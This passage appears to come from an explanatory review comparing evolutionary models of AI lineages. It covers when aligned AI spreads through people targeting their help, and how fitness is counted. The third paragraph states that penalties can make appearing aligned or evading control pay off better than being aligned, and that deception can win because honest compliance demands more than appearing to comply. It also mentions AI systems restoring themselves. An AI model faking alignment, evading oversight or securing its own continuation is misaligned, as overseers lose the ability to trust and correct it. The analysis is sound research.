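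Aligned lineages gain no advantage from helping people in general. If AI makes people richer and they run more AI of every kind, self-directed lineages gain as much as aligned ones without giving anything up to help. Alignment spreads only if people direct their help to aligned copies. Lo and Zhao derive a condition resembling Hamilton's rule, in which how accurately people target that help plays a role similar to relatedness.

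A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, shows the resemblance. Suppose that being aligned reduces a copy's offspring by one and being restored adds three. If people restore 90% of aligned copies and 30% of self-directed ones, the difference is 0.6, and alignment spreads because 0.6 × 3 is greater than 1. If they restore 80% and 60%, the difference is 0.2 and alignment declines, even though people still restore most aligned copies.

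In their model the advantage also disappears if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves, or if their numbers grow so much that people's help is spread too thinly. People may also stop targeting their help, because telling aligned systems from others takes effort and everybody shares the benefits. Penalties for self-directed systems work only within a range, because weak ones do not deter and strong ones can make appearing aligned or evading control more advantageous than being aligned. Harris reaches a similar conclusion about deception without penalties by assuming that deception adds to fitness, whereas in this model it can win because honest compliance demands more of a system than appearing to comply.

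### What each model counts

The four papers use closely related mathematics but differ in what is growing. The logarithm of Harris's lineage exponent is a long-run growth rate, like the one in the other three papers, so an exponent of 1.02 corresponds to a growth rate of about 0.02.

| Model | What fitness measures | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | Computing that people allot to a program's descendants | People's choices, fixed in advance for each program |
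| Lo and Zhao, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* | Long-run growth in the number of individuals with an inherited behaviour | Which action succeeds in a shared environment |
| Brennan and colleagues | Long-run growth in the number of copies of an agent | Whether people or automated tests reward the task or the rule |
| Lo and Zhao, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* | Long-run growth of an AI lineage | Shared failures, and restoration by people or by the AI itself |

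Fitness has a different meaning in other models. Lo and Zhao cite 2020 work by Han and colleagues on AI developers who compete under safety regulation. In evolutionary games of this kind, a developer's fitness is its payoff, and a strategy spreads when rivals imitate it.

The choice of what to count can determine whether a lineage appears to have grown or shrunk. Suppose a developer replaces 1,000 copies of a small model with 100 copies of its successor, each of which needs 20 times as much computing. The lineage's computing has doubled, so its fitness is 2 on Harris's definition. It has a tenth as many copies, so it has multiplied by 0.1 on the definition that Brennan and colleagues use. They also allow a lineage to consist of either the running copies of a model family or the successive versions of an agent. If versions are counted, the developer has replaced one version with another, so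 the lineage has neither grown nor shrunk.
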